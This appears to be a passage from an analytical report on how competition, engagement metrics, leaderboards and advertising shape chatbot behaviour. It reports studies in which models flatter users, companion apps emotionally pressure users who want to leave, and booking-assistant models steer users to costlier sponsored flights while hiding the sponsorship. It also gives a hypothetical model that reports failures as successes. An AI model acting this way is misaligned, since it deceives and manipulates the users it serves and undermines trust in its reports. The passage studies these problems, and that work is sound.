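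Even so, the results fit the prediction that competition preserves faults that buyers like. A company that ran the live-chat experiment as a product test would see higher ratings and a stronger intention to return, but it would not measure the apologies that people never made. Part of the harm also falls on the person who would have received the apology, and that person is not the company's customer.

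Cheng and colleagues told some participants that a reply came from a person and others that it came from an AI system. Participants rated the "human" advice more highly, but flattery affected their judgement just as much in both cases. Labelling answers as AI-generated therefore seems unlikely to protect users. Participants also often described flattering models as "objective", "fair" or "honest", and users can't easily punish a company for flattery when they mistake it for objectivity.

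### Warmth that brings agreement with it

In one of the experiments with imagined disputes, Cheng and colleagues also compared a friendly, human-like tone with a neutral, machine-like one. Tone had no significant effect on participants' judgement of the dispute, their rating of the advice or their intention to return. Participants seem to have responded to the agreement rather than the friendly wording.

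Developers may make a model agree with users more even when they try to change only its tone. In *Training language models to be warm can reduce accuracy and increase sycophancy*, Ibrahim, Hafner and Rocher (2026) instructed GPT-4o to rewrite 3,667 chatbot answers from real conversations in a warmer style while preserving their meaning and accuracy. They then fine-tuned five models on the rewritten answers, ranging from a Llama model with eight billion parameters to GPT-4o.

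The warm models made more mistakes on every kind of question tested. Errors rose by 8.6 percentage points on medical questions, 8.4 on questions that invite common misconceptions, 5.4 on conspiracy theories and 4.9 on trivia. The average increase was 7.4 points, and the original models had error rates between 4% and 35%. The paper's abstract gives a range of 10 to 30 points, which is well above this average and must describe particular conditions.

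The gap between the warm and original models grew when users said something about themselves or their beliefs:

| What the user added to the question | Extra errors by warm models (percentage points) |
|---|---|
| Nothing | 7.4 |
| A mistaken belief about the answer | 11.0 |
| An expression of sadness | 11.9 |
| Admiration or deference towards the model | 5.2 |

Warm models were therefore least reliable with users who were sad or mistaken, who may need accurate answers most.

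Fine-tuning can itself damage a model, so the researchers checked whether warmth was responsible. They trained three of the models on the same conversations rewritten in a cold, concise style. These models did about as well as the originals, and in some conditions better. The warm models also wrote shorter answers, but adjusting for length reduced the average effect only from 7.4 points to 7.0. Instructing a model to be warm, without fine-tuning it, produced similar errors, though the effect was smaller and less consistent.

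Ibrahim and colleagues suggest that people who are being warm often avoid contradicting each other, so a model that learns one habit also learns the other. If so, the two traits are correlated, like brevity and poor arithmetic in the toy market, and a developer who only wanted a friendlier model could get one that also agrees with more falsehoods.

Standard tests might not reveal the change. The warm models scored about as well as the originals on general knowledge and mathematics, except that the smallest lost 8.6 points on general knowledge. They also refused harmful requests at similar rates. A developer who relied on these tests could approve the warm model, and users might then rate it higher because it agreed with them more.

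The experiment didn't test what users would choose, and it used a simpler training method than large developers do. Ibrahim and colleagues suggest rewarding accuracy and warmth together, or training on examples of kind disagreement, such as a skilled therapist's answers, but they didn't test either remedy.

### Keeping users who want to leave

A chatbot can also prolong a conversation without pleasing the user. *Emotional Manipulation by AI Companions* (De Freitas, Oğuz-Uğuralp and Kaan-Uğuralp, 2025) studied what companion apps do when a user says goodbye, which signals that the user is about to leave. These apps offer friendship, romance or emotional support, and most earn money from subscriptions, advertising or extra features, so longer use can bring in more revenue. Across three sets of conversations, between 12% and 23% contained a goodbye, and the share exceeded half in the longest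 conversations.

The researchers tested six apps, collecting 200 of each app's replies to goodbyes. Two of the researchers then judged whether each reply used emotional pressure, such as complaining that the user was leaving too soon or pretending to hold the user back.

| App | Replies with emotional pressure |
|---|---|
| PolyBuzz | 59% |
| Talkie | 57% |
| Replika | 31% |
| Character.ai | 26.5% |
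| Chai | 13.5% |
| Flourish | 0% |

The paper's headline figure of 37% is the average for the first five apps; including Flourish would lower it to 31%. The abstract refers to "real farewells", but GPT-4o wrote the users' side of each conversation and the researchers supplied the goodbyes. The replies came from real apps, so the test still shows how those products behaved.

Flourish is a wellness app run by a public benefit corporation, and it sold no premium extras at the time. Its result fits the idea that business models influence behaviour, though a single app is weak evidence. De Freitas and colleagues don't know whether developers asked for the clingy replies, optimisation produced them or they emerged some other way. On PolyBuzz, Talkie and Character.ai, the researchers chose from characters that the app displayed as popular, so users may have helped to select for clinginess by choosing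 those characters, even if no developer wanted it.

To measure the effect on people, the researchers had 1,161 adults chat with an AI companion for 15 minutes and then say goodbye. The companion replied either neutrally or with one of five manipulative messages based on those from the apps. Participants could leave at once or continue for up to 10 minutes. In a separate experiment, 1,137 people read a short exchange from a fictional app and rated how likely they would be to stop using it.

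| Reply to the goodbye | Average further time in chat | Average further messages | Intention to quit (0–100) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Neutral farewell | 16 seconds | 0.2 | 46 |
| Hints that it has one more thing to say | 98 seconds | 3.6 | 43 |
| Pretends to grab the user's arm | 63 seconds | 1.6 | 74 |
| Demands an answer | 55 seconds | 1.5 | 60 |
| Complains that the user is leaving early | 43 seconds | 1.0 | 48 |
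| Pleads that it needs the user | 42 seconds | 0.9 | 70 |

All five manipulative replies kept people in the conversation longer than the neutral farewell. The largest effect, reported as a 14-fold increase in engagement, amounted to about three messages and 80 seconds. Participants said goodbye because the experiment told them to, so they may have been less determined to leave than someone with a reason to go.

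An engagement measure would count the extra messages as success, but statistical tests linked them to curiosity and anger, with no significant role for enjoyment or guilt. The researchers also read 250 conversations in which participants had replied to a manipulative message. About three quarters repeated that they wanted to leave, and 43% responded politely, sometimes reassuring the chatbot that it had been good company.

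Pretending to restrain users or pleading with them greatly increased their intention to quit, so a company that tracked lost customers would have a reason to remove those replies. The hint about one more thing to say kept people longest and did not significantly increase their intention to quit, warn others or hold the company liable. Competition could therefore remove the crude forms of manipulation but leave the most effective one. In a follow-up experiment with 1,160 people, the hint worked equally well after five minutes of conversation and after fifteen, so it doesn't depend on a long relationship.

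Users still have some defence. Harvard VPAL's *Emotional Manipulation by AI Companions* (2026), a later summary of the research, reports that people who perceived manipulative intent were less drawn in by curiosity. But the experiments measured only what people did in the minutes after a goodbye and what they said about quitting, not whether they came back the next day.

### Longer conversations and returning users

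Two years before the farewell study, Chai Research, which runs one of the companion apps in that study, had measured whether users actually came back. *Rewarding Chatbots for Real-World Engagement with Millions of Users* (Irvine, Boubert and colleagues, 2023) describes live tests of GPT-J, a small open model that Chai had fine-tuned on novels. The model is primitive by today's standards, but the paper is an unusually open account of a company choosing a chatbot's replies to keep users engaged.

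For each message from a user, the chatbot wrote four possible replies. A separate reward model scored them, and the user saw only the one with the highest score. This did not change the chatbot itself. Chai needed no paid raters because it trained the reward model on how users had reacted to replies in past conversations. One version of the reward model predicted whether the user would continue the conversation, another whether the user would accept the reply rather than press a button to get a different one, and a third whether both would happen.

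Chai assigned separate groups of new users to these versions and to a chatbot without a reward model, and followed them for 30 days. The table shows changes relative to the chatbot without a reward model, with the change in the share of users active on day 30 in the last column.

| What the reward model predicted | Conversation length | Requests for a different reply | Retention on day 30 |
|---|---|---|---|
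| The user continues | +23.6% | −8.7% | +12.1% |
| The user accepts the reply | +3.6% | −7.9% | +24.7% |
| Both | +16.8% | −8.2% | +30.3% |

These are relative gains. The paper gives no base rate, but if, for example, 10% of users would normally have been active on day 30, the best version would have raised the share to about 13%. The margin of error for each retention figure is about 4.5 percentage points, so the difference between the second and third versions may be due to chance.

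The version with the longest conversations had the smallest gain in retention, so a company that pursues time spent can sacrifice some retention, and vice versa. All three versions reduced requests for a different reply by about 8%, so a drop in disliked replies doesn't explain why their retention differed. The paper includes no other explanation.

Its abstract obscures the difference: there, an increase of up to 70% in conversation length "translates to" an increase of more than 30% in retention. In the test that measured both, the version with the 30% gain in retention had conversations only 16.8% longer. The paper also reads like an unfinished draft, with the letter X in place of some numbers, so its smaller results deserve caution.

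Users' explicit ratings were a weaker guide. On Chai's four-star scale, 84% of rated replies received the top score. Choosing replies by their predicted chance of getting four stars lengthened conversations by only 1.2%, within the 2.5-point margin of error, while choosing by the chance of at least three stars lengthened them by 9.8%. Avoiding bad replies seems to have mattered more than picking outstanding ones.

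Choosing from eight candidate replies instead of four made conversations 6.9% longer, and choosing from sixteen made them 13.6% longer than with four. Computing costs and users' impatience limited how hard Chai could optimise for engagement, at least in 2023. The company kept to four candidates because more would have cost more and slowed the chatbot down, and even one second of added delay shortened conversations by 3%.

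The tests didn't distinguish users who returned because they were entertained or less lonely from those who were unhealthily attached. Chai was known to optimise for engagement, yet in the later farewell results its app used emotional pressure less often than any other except Flourish. Its models may have changed completely by then.

### Choosing updates by A/B test

Chai deliberately built a reward for engagement, but a company could get a similar result without one, as the AI researcher Daniel Paleka argues in *A/B testing could lead LLMs to retain users instead of helping them*. Companies change their chatbots often. Paleka counted five announced updates to ChatGPT in October 2025, and 92 changes to Claude Code, Anthropic's coding tool. Even one new line in a model's standing instructions can alter its answers to unrelated questions. If a company releases only the updates that improve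 retention in an A/B test, unintended changes in behaviour that bring users back will tend to survive.

Paleka compares this to a simple form of reinforcement learning in which each attempt scores either 1 or 0. The training software strengthens the behaviour that led to a success and does nothing after a failure. In an A/B test, the company similarly keeps a whole update if retention rises and discards it otherwise.

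He acknowledges that this is weak optimisation, because each test gives only one bit of information, whether to release the update. He doubts that it had played a major part in models' behaviour when he wrote. But small effects can add up. Suppose, with invented numbers, that a company tests 60 updates a year and that each randomly makes the chatbot more or less clingy, with a standard deviation of one unit. Suppose also that changes in clinginess are only weakly correlated with changes in retention, at 0.2, and that the company keeps every update that raises retention.

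| | After one year | After four years |
|---|---|---|
| Average rise in clinginess | 4.8 units | 19 units |
| Standard deviation due to chance | 5.4 units | 11 units |

Chance could easily hide or reverse the trend after one year, but probably not after four, because the average effect grows in proportion to the number of updates, while the random variation grows only with the square root of that number. The calculation assumes that the tests measure retention perfectly and that the company never starts over with a new model, so real drift could be much slower.

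The argument also depends on which measures companies use. Paleka thinks the main ones are probably retention and engagement, because they are easier to measure than helpfulness and more directly tied to revenue, though this is partly a guess. He notes that OpenAI tracked hourly retention when looking for faults in its coding tool Codex, and that in September 2025 it bought Statsig, which makes A/B testing software. But OpenAI doesn't decide on retention alone, and its managers don't have to side with trial users every time, as they did with the flattering update of April 2025.

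To find out whether such selection is happening, Paleka proposes testing whether models try to keep users by means other than helping them. The behaviours he would measure include:

- agreeing with misconceptions
- adding follow-up questions after fully answering the user
- avoiding "I don't know", which might send the user to another model
- tolerating or encouraging one-sided emotional attachment
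- recommending a paid upgrade when a rival offers the same feature free

He also suspects that these habits could spread to other tasks. A model that avoids mentioning rivals might choose its maker's models when it writes software, even if others were cheaper or better. A model that prolongs its relationship with a student might teach less in each session. He thinks all of this could be measured in principle, but doesn't think the retention score in DarkBench, a test for manipulative chatbot behaviour, covers it well.

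Developers could run such tests on the versions before and after each update to see whether those kept after A/B testing were more likely to have these habits. The answer is hard to predict. For example, Meta's training for hearts made follow-up questions rarer, even though they seem like an obvious way to keep someone talking.

OpenAI had taken a more favourable view of returning users in *What we're optimizing ChatGPT for* (August 2025). It wrote that it cares less about clicks or time spent than about whether people leave having done what they came to do. It also pays attention to whether they return daily, weekly or monthly, because this shows that ChatGPT is "useful enough to come back to". OpenAI concludes that its goals align with those of its users, since people whom ChatGPT genuinely helps will want it to do more for them.

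Chai's results show that OpenAI is right to distinguish whether people return from how long they spend on a product. Most people plausibly return to ChatGPT because it is useful, but high overall retention doesn't show that an update which raises retention has made the product more useful. An A/B test compares two versions, and both may be useful enough to bring people back. If the new version is equally useful and slightly more flattering, any rise in retention comes from the flattery.

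Cheng and colleagues found a case in which retention and benefit could diverge, because people intended to return to the adviser that made them less willing to repair a relationship. But the researchers measured only intentions, and people often don't do what they say they will. A direct test of OpenAI's claim would compare the effects of many updates on retention with their effects on an independent measure of benefit. One such measure, suggested by OpenAI's stated aim, would be to ask people later whether they accomplished what they came for and whether the answer held up.

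### Whether users learn to prefer candour

People sometimes come to value a critic whose advice they disliked at first. If this happened often with chatbots, competition would eventually favour candid ones, even though users prefer flattery at first. Cheng and colleagues couldn't observe such a change of opinion, because their participants rated the chatbot straight after one conversation, before they could find out whether an apology would have ended the quarrel.

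Users do object to some behaviour that keeps them talking. In the farewell study, the most needy and controlling replies prolonged the conversation but made people want to quit the app. People could easily see what those replies were doing, whereas Cheng's participants often mistook flattery for objectivity. Someone won't learn to avoid a flattering chatbot by using it for longer if she never notices the flattery or never learns how her decisions harmed her.

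Candour is closer to an experience quality when the subject is code and to a credence quality when it is a personal dispute. A programmer whose assistant praises a faulty design will see the program fail, and may switch to a blunter assistant. Someone who follows bad advice about a friend may lose touch with the friend and blame him rather than the assistant. Competition might therefore reward honesty in coding tools sooner than in companion apps.

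A good test would randomly assign people to a flattering or a candid chatbot for several months and then let them choose which to keep using. It would also record how their decisions turned out, ideally with reports from other people affected by them. Chai's 30-day trial randomly assigned real users, but it compared ways of prolonging engagement rather than degrees of candour. A large company could run the longer test with its ordinary A/B testing tools, but it would have to keep some users on each version for months and pay for follow-up surveys. It might also learn that its more profitable version was worse for its users.

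## Market data: rankings, switching and advertising

Outside experiments, people's choices reach developers through public rankings, app installs and deletions, and the advertising revenue their attention brings in.

### How votes become a ranking

The best-known ranking is Arena, which began in 2023 as Chatbot Arena, a research project at the University of California, Berkeley, and later became LMArena, then Arena. A visitor types a request and sees answers from two unnamed models. *AI Isn't Getting Dumber, We're Getting Pickier* (2026) explains that the visitor can vote for either answer, call a tie or mark both as bad, and learns the models' names only afterwards. Hiding the names prevents voters from favouring a famous company, but they can still favour an answer because it flatters them.

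Arena turns votes into scores with the Bradley–Terry model, a method also used for ranking players in sports. Each model i has a strength πᵢ, and the probability that it beats model j is

πᵢ / (πᵢ + πⱼ).

Software finds the strengths that make the recorded votes most likely. If model X beats Y in three votes out of four, and Y beats Z in two out of three, strengths of 6, 2 and 1 fit these results. X should then beat Z in six votes out of seven, even if voters have never compared the two. Arena publishes the strengths on a logarithmic scale, where a lead of 100 points means winning about 64% of votes and a lead of 17 points means winning about 52%. The scores are relative, so a fault that all models share doesn't lower any model's rank.

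### Publishing the best of many

*The Leaderboard Illusion* (Singh, Nan and colleagues, 2025) examined data from two million of these contests. Several of the researchers worked at Cohere, whose models compete on Arena. They found that some companies tested many unnamed versions of a model before choosing one to release. Meta tested 27 versions before releasing Llama 4, plus 16 on a separate ranking for models that handle images. Google tested ten. The researchers found no private tests by academic laboratories.

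Choosing the highest-scoring of many versions inflates the reported score, even if the versions are identical. After n votes, the chance error in a score has a standard deviation of about 347/√n points, assuming evenly matched opponents and no ties. The best of N identical versions scores, on average, κ standard deviations too high, where κ is the multiplier from the earlier example of choosing by approval. κ is about 1.5 for ten versions and 2.0 for 27.

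| Versions tested | Average inflation, 1,000 votes each | Average inflation, 3,000 votes each |
|---|---|---|
| 2 | 6 points | 4 points |
| 10 | 17 points | 10 points |
| 27 | 22 points | 13 points |
| 50 | 25 points | 14 points |

Singh and colleagues tried this on Arena by submitting two identical copies of a Cohere model. One scored 1052 and the other 1069, with four other models ranked between them. LMArena objected in *Our Response to 'The Leaderboard Illusion' Writeup* that the margins of error overlapped, so the scores were not evidence that the copies differed. That is correct, but a company that published only the higher score would have gained four places by luck.

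The operators' objection to the paper's simulation is stronger, because the simulation depends on an arbitrary assumption about how much versions vary. The paper also reports the result inconsistently, giving a gain of about 100 points for ten versions in one place and about 50 points for 20 versions in another. LMArena estimates a gain of about 11 points after 50 tests and 3,000 votes, close to the 14 in the table, and says the inflation disappears as new votes come in.

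However, new votes remove only the part of the winner's lead that is due to luck. In an invented example, if the true popularity of 27 versions varies with a standard deviation of 20 points and each version gets 1,000 votes, the winner will on average score about 46 points above the average version. About 11 of those points are luck and will fade, but the other 35 will remain because voters prefer that version. Differences of this size are plausible. When Singh and colleagues submitted two different versions of a larger Cohere model, the scores were 38 points apart, with nine other models in between.

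The operators see this lasting gain as a benefit. In a statement quoted by The Decoder, they wrote that if testing helps developers fit their models to the preferences of millions of people, "that's a positive thing". Whether they are right depends on how well votes reflect usefulness. A company that picks its release by Arena score is selecting for voters' approval, which in the earlier example led to a more flattering and less useful model.

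LMArena also denied favouring large companies. It said that its policy on unreleased models had been public since March 2024, that any developer could submit as many versions as it had room for, and that it had tested nine unreleased models for Cohere in 2025. It added that it publishes a score only for the model a company releases. Willison thought this last reply skipped over the paper's point. A company can look at all its private scores before deciding what to release.

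Developers receive voters' requests as well as their votes. Singh and colleagues estimated that Google and OpenAI had each received about a fifth of all Arena data. To test the data's value, they fine-tuned a seven-billion-parameter model on three mixtures of examples. They then compared it with a Llama model on 500 difficult requests drawn from Arena. It won 23.5% of comparisons when trained with no Arena data and 49.9% when Arena data made up 70% of the mixture. Its score on a general knowledge test fell from 66.5% to 65.9%. LMArena pointed out that an AI model judged these comparisons, so the experiment can't show how much the data would raise a score from human voters. The results do suggest that a developer can fit a model to Arena's kind of question without making it more knowledgeable.

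### The Llama 4 episode

When Meta released Llama 4 in April 2025, its Maverick model took second place on Arena. Users were confused because the Maverick they could try seemed no better than models ranked below it. *Researchers Say the Most Popular Tool for Grading AIs Unfairly Favors Meta* reports that Meta had entered a slightly different version, "optimized for conversationality", which probably explains the mismatch. In the contests Arena then published, this version often gave long, chatty answers with many emoji.

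In a statement quoted by Willison (2025), Arena's operators said Meta should have made it clearer that the model was "a customized model to optimize for human preference". They tightened their rules and added the version Meta had actually released, which ranked 32nd, according to press reports at the time.

The two versions came from the same company and the same generation of models, so the drop of 30 places is fairly good evidence that tuning a model for voters raises its rank, although outsiders don't know everything that differed between them. The episode is also an odd case of selection, because most people didn't get to use the version that won the votes. People could discover the mismatch because Meta had made the released model freely available. A mismatch would be harder to detect in a model available only through its maker's app.

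### Rankings in late 2026

Companies can still test many private versions. Under Arena's rules of April 2026, a model tested in this way has only a preliminary score until enough people have voted on it after its release. The later votes help correct scores that were high by luck, but companies can still choose the version that voters like most. A company that shows a model on Arena before its public release must also confirm in writing that the released model is identical to the one tested, and Arena removes the model if they differ. LMArena's *Leaderboard Policy* of September 2025 had no such requirement.

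Arena no longer relies only on votes. According to its *Leaderboard Changelog*, in June 2026 Arena began ranking agents (models that carry out tasks with software tools) by what happens in real sessions. The signals include whether users download the resulting files, express disapproval or ask for another attempt. In October it added an Alignment Index, which covers unauthorised actions, false attribution and deceptive claims to have completed a task. Such a ranking could reveal faults that buyers would miss, but it is too early to tell whether buyers will pay attention to it.

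These new measures are proxies too, and some have already had flaws. Until September 30, an Arena score meant to show how well a model responds to correction counted only whether the model fixed mistakes the user had pointed out, so a model that made more mistakes had more chances to do well. Arena changed the score so that getting something right the first time also counts.

Developers clearly care about these rankings. The Next Web's *Arena, the AI leaderboard everyone uses* (2026) reports that leading AI companies routinely cite their Arena positions when they launch models. By June 2026, Arena had annualized revenue of $100 million from detailed evaluations that it sells to AI developers and other businesses, so some of its income comes from companies it ranks. This evidence doesn't show how many customers choose a model by its rank, so the pressure that rankings put on developers is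 better documented than their influence on buyers.

### Who is switching assistants

Sensor Tower, which estimates how many people use apps, has published the most widely cited figures on AI assistants. The table combines its May 2026 figures, as reported in eMarketer's *ChatGPT’s market share decline marks AI’s shift from models to distribution* and Tech Newsday's *ChatGPT falls below 50% market share, Gemini and Claude gain ground* (2026).

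| Assistant | Monthly users | Share |
|---|---|---|
| ChatGPT | 1.1 billion | 46.4% |
| Gemini (Google) | 662 million | 27.7% |
| Claude (Anthropic) | 245 million | 10.3% |

ChatGPT's share had been falling since September 2025 and first dropped below 50% in March, according to eMarketer, but its mobile app was still gaining users. Sensor Tower's *State of AI 2026* (2026) records that the app reached one billion monthly users for the first time in May, when ChatGPT's share was 46.4%.

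The numbers are consistent if a person who uses two assistants counts twice. Dividing each assistant's users by its share gives a total of about 2.4 billion in all three cases. Suppose 100 people use only ChatGPT and 60 of them start using Gemini as well. ChatGPT's share falls from 100% to 62.5%, although it hasn't lost any users. Some people certainly leave, but the shares don't measure how many.

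However, ChatGPT, Gemini and the Chinese assistant DeepSeek accounted for nearly 90% of the time people spent in AI assistant apps in the first quarter of 2026. Claude and all the other assistants shared the rest.

Even a precise count of the users who left a model wouldn't show why they left. eMarketer attributes much of the change in market share to distribution. Google can offer Gemini to people who already use its search engine, phones and office software, whereas OpenAI has no comparable set of products for ChatGPT. A rise in Gemini's share could mean that people like its answers or that they came across it on a new phone. A better test of whether users leave because of a fault would count departures just after a model changed, while its price and distribution stayed the same.

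We can still learn something from the data about how free users are to leave. In Jagadeesan and colleagues' model of two platforms, users could stay with a worse provider because no one gained by moving alone. Hundreds of millions of people have started using ChatGPT's rivals, so this problem has not kept those rivals out of the market.

### The uninstalls of February 2026

The clearest sudden reaction followed a dispute over military use of AI. On 27 February 2026, OpenAI announced an agreement with the Pentagon that would in effect replace Anthropic's models with its own on classified systems. Anthropic had refused to give up conditions it considered a matter of ethics, and many people took its side.

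*ChatGPT Uninstalls Surge Amidst Deal With US Department of War* (Lee, 2026) reports, using Sensor Tower's data, that US uninstalls of the ChatGPT app were 295% higher on the Saturday than the day before. Downloads of ChatGPT fell by 13% that day and another 5% on the Sunday, while downloads of Claude rose by 37% on the Friday and then by 51% (Republic World, 2026). One-star reviews of ChatGPT in Apple's app store rose by 775% on the Saturday, according to The Philadelphia Inquirer (2026), and Claude became the most popular iPhone app in the United States.

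A rise of 295% means almost four times as many uninstalls as on the day before, but the size of the loss depends on how many people normally delete the app. Republic World gives ChatGPT's usual "daily uninstall rate" as 9%. This is presumably the normal day-to-day change in uninstalls, since an app that lost 9% of its users every day would lose nine tenths of them within a month. If one US user in 1,000 normally deleted the app each day, about four in 1,000 did so on that Saturday. If that had continued for a week, ChatGPT would have lost an extra 2% of its US users.

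It is unclear how long the rise lasted. Particle.news' *ChatGPT Loses Majority Share as Gemini and Claude Close the Gap*, an automated summary of Sensor Tower's later report, mentions a spike in uninstalls in March and describes Claude's resulting gains as short-term. ChatGPT's app had a record number of users in May, which also suggests that any worldwide loss was small or soon made up. ChatGPT's market share had started falling five months before the agreement, so the agreement can't be the main cause of that fall.

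The timing makes it likely that the news caused the uninstalls, but users were reacting to the company's conduct. They had no new reason to think that ChatGPT's answers had become worse, and someone who moved to Claude might still have been happy with ChatGPT's answers. The episode therefore shows reputational pressure on a company's decisions about customers and contracts. It is much weaker evidence that users would leave over a fault in the model, because they would first have to notice the fault and then blame the model for it. The dispute with the Pentagon, by contrast, was headline news, and users could easily download the app of a rival that had taken the opposite position.

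### What advertising pays for

When someone leaves a free app, the developer loses no subscription fee but can no longer show that person ads. Advertising also changes what a developer gains from a longer conversation. Suppose, with invented numbers, that each message costs the developer one cent in computing, a subscriber pays $20 a month and sees no ads, and ads shown to free users bring in an average of 1.5 cents per message. Each extra message then earns the developer half a cent from a free user but reduces its profit on a subscriber by one cent.

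| Plan | Monthly profit at 1,000 messages | Monthly profit at 1,500 messages |
|---|---|---|
| Subscription | $10 | $5 |
| Free, without ads | −$10 | −$15 |
| Free, with ads | $5 | $7.50 |

Extra messages from a subscriber reduce profit unless they make the subscriber more likely to renew, while extra messages on a plan with ads add to profit whenever the ads earn more than the messages cost. OpenAI's terms reflect this difference by letting users of the free plan turn off ads if they accept fewer messages a day.

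The incentive also depends on what advertisers pay for. If they pay for views, the developer gains from more conversation. If they pay for purchases, it gains more from conversations that end in a sale, so a short chat about choosing a laptop may be worth more than an hour of companionship. Ads can also give a developer a reason to improve its free plan. In the economic model in *Monetizing Intelligence* (2026), better free answers make advertising more valuable, but they also make interruptions more harmful to users and the free plan more attractive to subscribers. Some users of the plan with the most ads are better off in the model than they would be if the company sold only subscriptions, while users of the other plans are worse off.

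OpenAI began testing ads in the United States on February 9, 2026, with adults on its free plan and its cheap Go plan. OpenAI's *Testing ads in ChatGPT* (2026) announced pilots in Canada, Australia and New Zealand in March and recorded launches in five more countries, including Britain and Japan, by August. OpenAI's *A milestone in expanding access to AI* (2026) reports that ad revenue reached a rate of $1 billion a year at the end of August. OpenAI's *ChatGPT Ads expands to 26 new countries* says ads were available in 89 countries by October 21, but The Information's *OpenAI Expands ChatGPT Ads to 26 More Countries* gives the number as 83.

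More than 100,000 advertisers had run campaigns by then, but many didn't keep advertising. AdExchanger's *ChatGPT Ads Is Expanding To New Markets And Exploring New Ad Formats* cites an estimate of about 60,000 active advertisers in early October. Revenue was also running below OpenAI's original forecast of $2.4 billion for the year.

Google shows ads above, below and sometimes within the AI summaries in its search results, while Anthropic has promised to keep Claude free of ads, as *Generative AI Advertising as a Problem of Trustworthy Commercial Intervention* (2026) describes.

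### Hitzig's criticism and OpenAI's safeguards

Zoë Hitzig, an economist who had worked at OpenAI for two years, resigned as the ad tests began and explained why in the *New York Times*. She didn't think all advertising was wrong, and she expected the first ads to follow OpenAI's rules. But she feared that later ones would not, because the company was building a business that would give it strong incentives to override them. She thought the same had happened at Facebook. People had told ChatGPT about their medical fears, relationships and religious beliefs, partly because they thought it had no hidden agenda. Hitzig argued that advertising based on what they had shared could manipulate them in ways that nobody yet has the tools to understand or prevent.

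As its main safeguard, OpenAI promises that ads don't influence ChatGPT's answers and that it will always label them and keep them separate from the answers. It chooses ads by matching advertisers with the topic of the conversation, the user's past chats and past reactions to ads. Advertisers don't see conversations. During the tests, OpenAI didn't show ads to users it believed were under 18 or near sensitive topics such as mental health and politics. In March, it reported that ads had not affected its measures of user trust.

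If OpenAI keeps this promise, an airline can't buy a recommendation in an answer, but OpenAI still has an incentive to prolong conversations. A company could keep every answer free of advertisers' influence and still use A/B tests to choose updates that lead people to send more messages. Outsiders can't see whether OpenAI does this. One way to find out would be to show ads to randomly chosen users for a year, develop separate models for the users with and without ads, and then compare the length and usefulness of the models' answers. An ordinary A/B test of ads would miss the effect because both groups would use the same model.

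So far, the public evidence for Hitzig's prediction concerns how the ads look. According to AdExchanger, they first appeared in a shaded box with a prominent "sponsored" label at the top, but by October the box was gone and the label had moved to one side. OpenAI maintains that the ads are still distinct from answers. *Monetizing Intelligence* cites an experiment in which labelling a recommended product as advertising reduced people's trust in the AI system. A company that loses trust through obvious labels has a reason to make them less obvious, although OpenAI may have had other reasons for the redesign. In September, OpenAI also began testing agents sponsored by businesses, according to Geo News' *OpenAI expands ChatGPT ads to Pakistan, 25 other countries* (2026). Advertisements may be harder to separate from answers in these agents.

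### When the model itself has a sponsor

Wu, Liu and colleagues (2026), in *Ads in AI Chatbots?*, tested how models behave without the separation. They set up 23 models as booking assistants for a travel company and suggested, but did not require, that the models favour certain sponsoring airlines. Each model had to recommend either a cheap flight or a sponsored one that cost almost twice as much.

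Eighteen of the 23 models recommended the sponsored flight more than half the time. The rate was 83% for xAI's Grok 4.1 Fast, 50% for GPT-5.1, 37% for Gemini 3 Pro and 28% for Claude 4.5 Opus. On average, the models recommended the expensive flight to 64% of users who seemed wealthy and 49% of those who seemed poor.

In another test, the user had already chosen an airline that wasn't a sponsor. Most models usually brought up a sponsored alternative anyway, and on average they hid the sponsorship in about 65% of those cases. Wu and colleagues found no false statements about the flights, so a check for factual errors would have missed the problem. Some of the paper's figures conflict. For example, the rate at which Claude 4.5 Opus mentioned the sponsored flight to poorer users is 28% in the text but at least 56% in a table.

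When Wu and colleagues gave the models the commission and the user's wealth, the models responded more consistently to the user's wealth, which suggests they weren't choosing flights to maximise the travel company's income. A simpler explanation is that developers train models to follow the instructions of the business that deploys them. Clearer instructions helped in many cases, but GPT-5.1 often chose the sponsored flight more than 90% of the time even when instructed to consider only the customer.

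In *Just Ask for a Table* (2026), Maier, Sopa and colleagues repeated the study with ten open models and two older OpenAI models. The open models recommended the sponsored flight 46.9% of the time, and the OpenAI models did so 53% of the time. When the user first asked for a neutral comparison table, the rate fell to 1.0% for the open models and zero for the OpenAI models. The table makes the price difference hard to miss, but users have to know to ask for one, and a table wouldn't help someone who needed different advice altogether. In a test with a user in financial trouble, the two OpenAI models promoted high-interest payday lenders in all 200 trials.

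The results depend heavily on how researchers score the answers. Maier and colleagues first measured a rate of 4.7% for sponsored flights, while the original paper implied about 65%. Their figure was low because the AI model grading the answers ran out of space before producing a grade. Neither study tested the ads in ChatGPT, which OpenAI places outside the answer. Both studies do suggest that keeping ads separate from answers is worthwhile, since many models will follow even a mild commercial suggestion.

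### Customers who pay for finished work

Hitzig suggested that businesses using AI for valuable work could pay a surcharge to fund free access for everyone else. Business customers already provide part of OpenAI's income through subscriptions and usage fees. A company that uses a model to process invoices or write software usually cares more about the cost of each finished piece of work than about how pleasant the model is to talk to.

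Suppose a business compares three models, again with invented numbers. Model A costs $1 per task and succeeds 60% of the time. Model B costs $1.50 and succeeds 90% of the time. Each failure that the business notices costs it $5 in staff time. Model C is like A, except that it reports its failures as successes, and the business notices only one in ten of them.

| Model | Price per task | Cost of noticed failures | Cost the business sees |
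|---|---|---|---|
| A | $1.00 | $2.00 | $3.00 |
| B | $1.50 | $0.50 | $2.00 |
| C | $1.00 | $0.20 | $1.20 |

Between A and B, the business chooses the more reliable model despite its higher price. But C looks cheapest of all, even though it fails as often as A. When buyers can't check whether work is finished, demand for finished work therefore also rewards models that pretend to finish it. A consumer app funded by advertising has a less direct link between revenue and finished work.

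Businesses can make such checks more easily than most consumers. They can run the same tasks through several models, keep records and employ people who understand the results. They can also spot needlessly long answers on their bills, although a developer that charges by the token still earns more from those answers. Outsiders see little of this because contracts and internal tests are usually private. A large contract may also reflect price, security or an existing relationship with the supplier, so even complete sales figures wouldn't show which behaviour the customer was paying for.

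A model's paying customer and its user can be different parties, as in Wu's experiment, where a travel company pays for the model and travellers use it. A model that recommends the expensive flight does what the company asked, and the company has a commercial reason to prefer it, at least until travellers start comparing prices elsewhere.

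## Case reports: ChatGPT's flattery, Grok and Character.AI

Market data show what users did but seldom how companies responded, so most of what outsiders know about those responses comes from case reports. The fullest report concerns GPT-4o, ChatGPT's default model from May 2024 until August 2025. Two shorter ones concern Grok, the chatbot built into Elon Musk's social network X, and Character.AI, an app for talking to invented characters.

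### How users' choices trained GPT-4o

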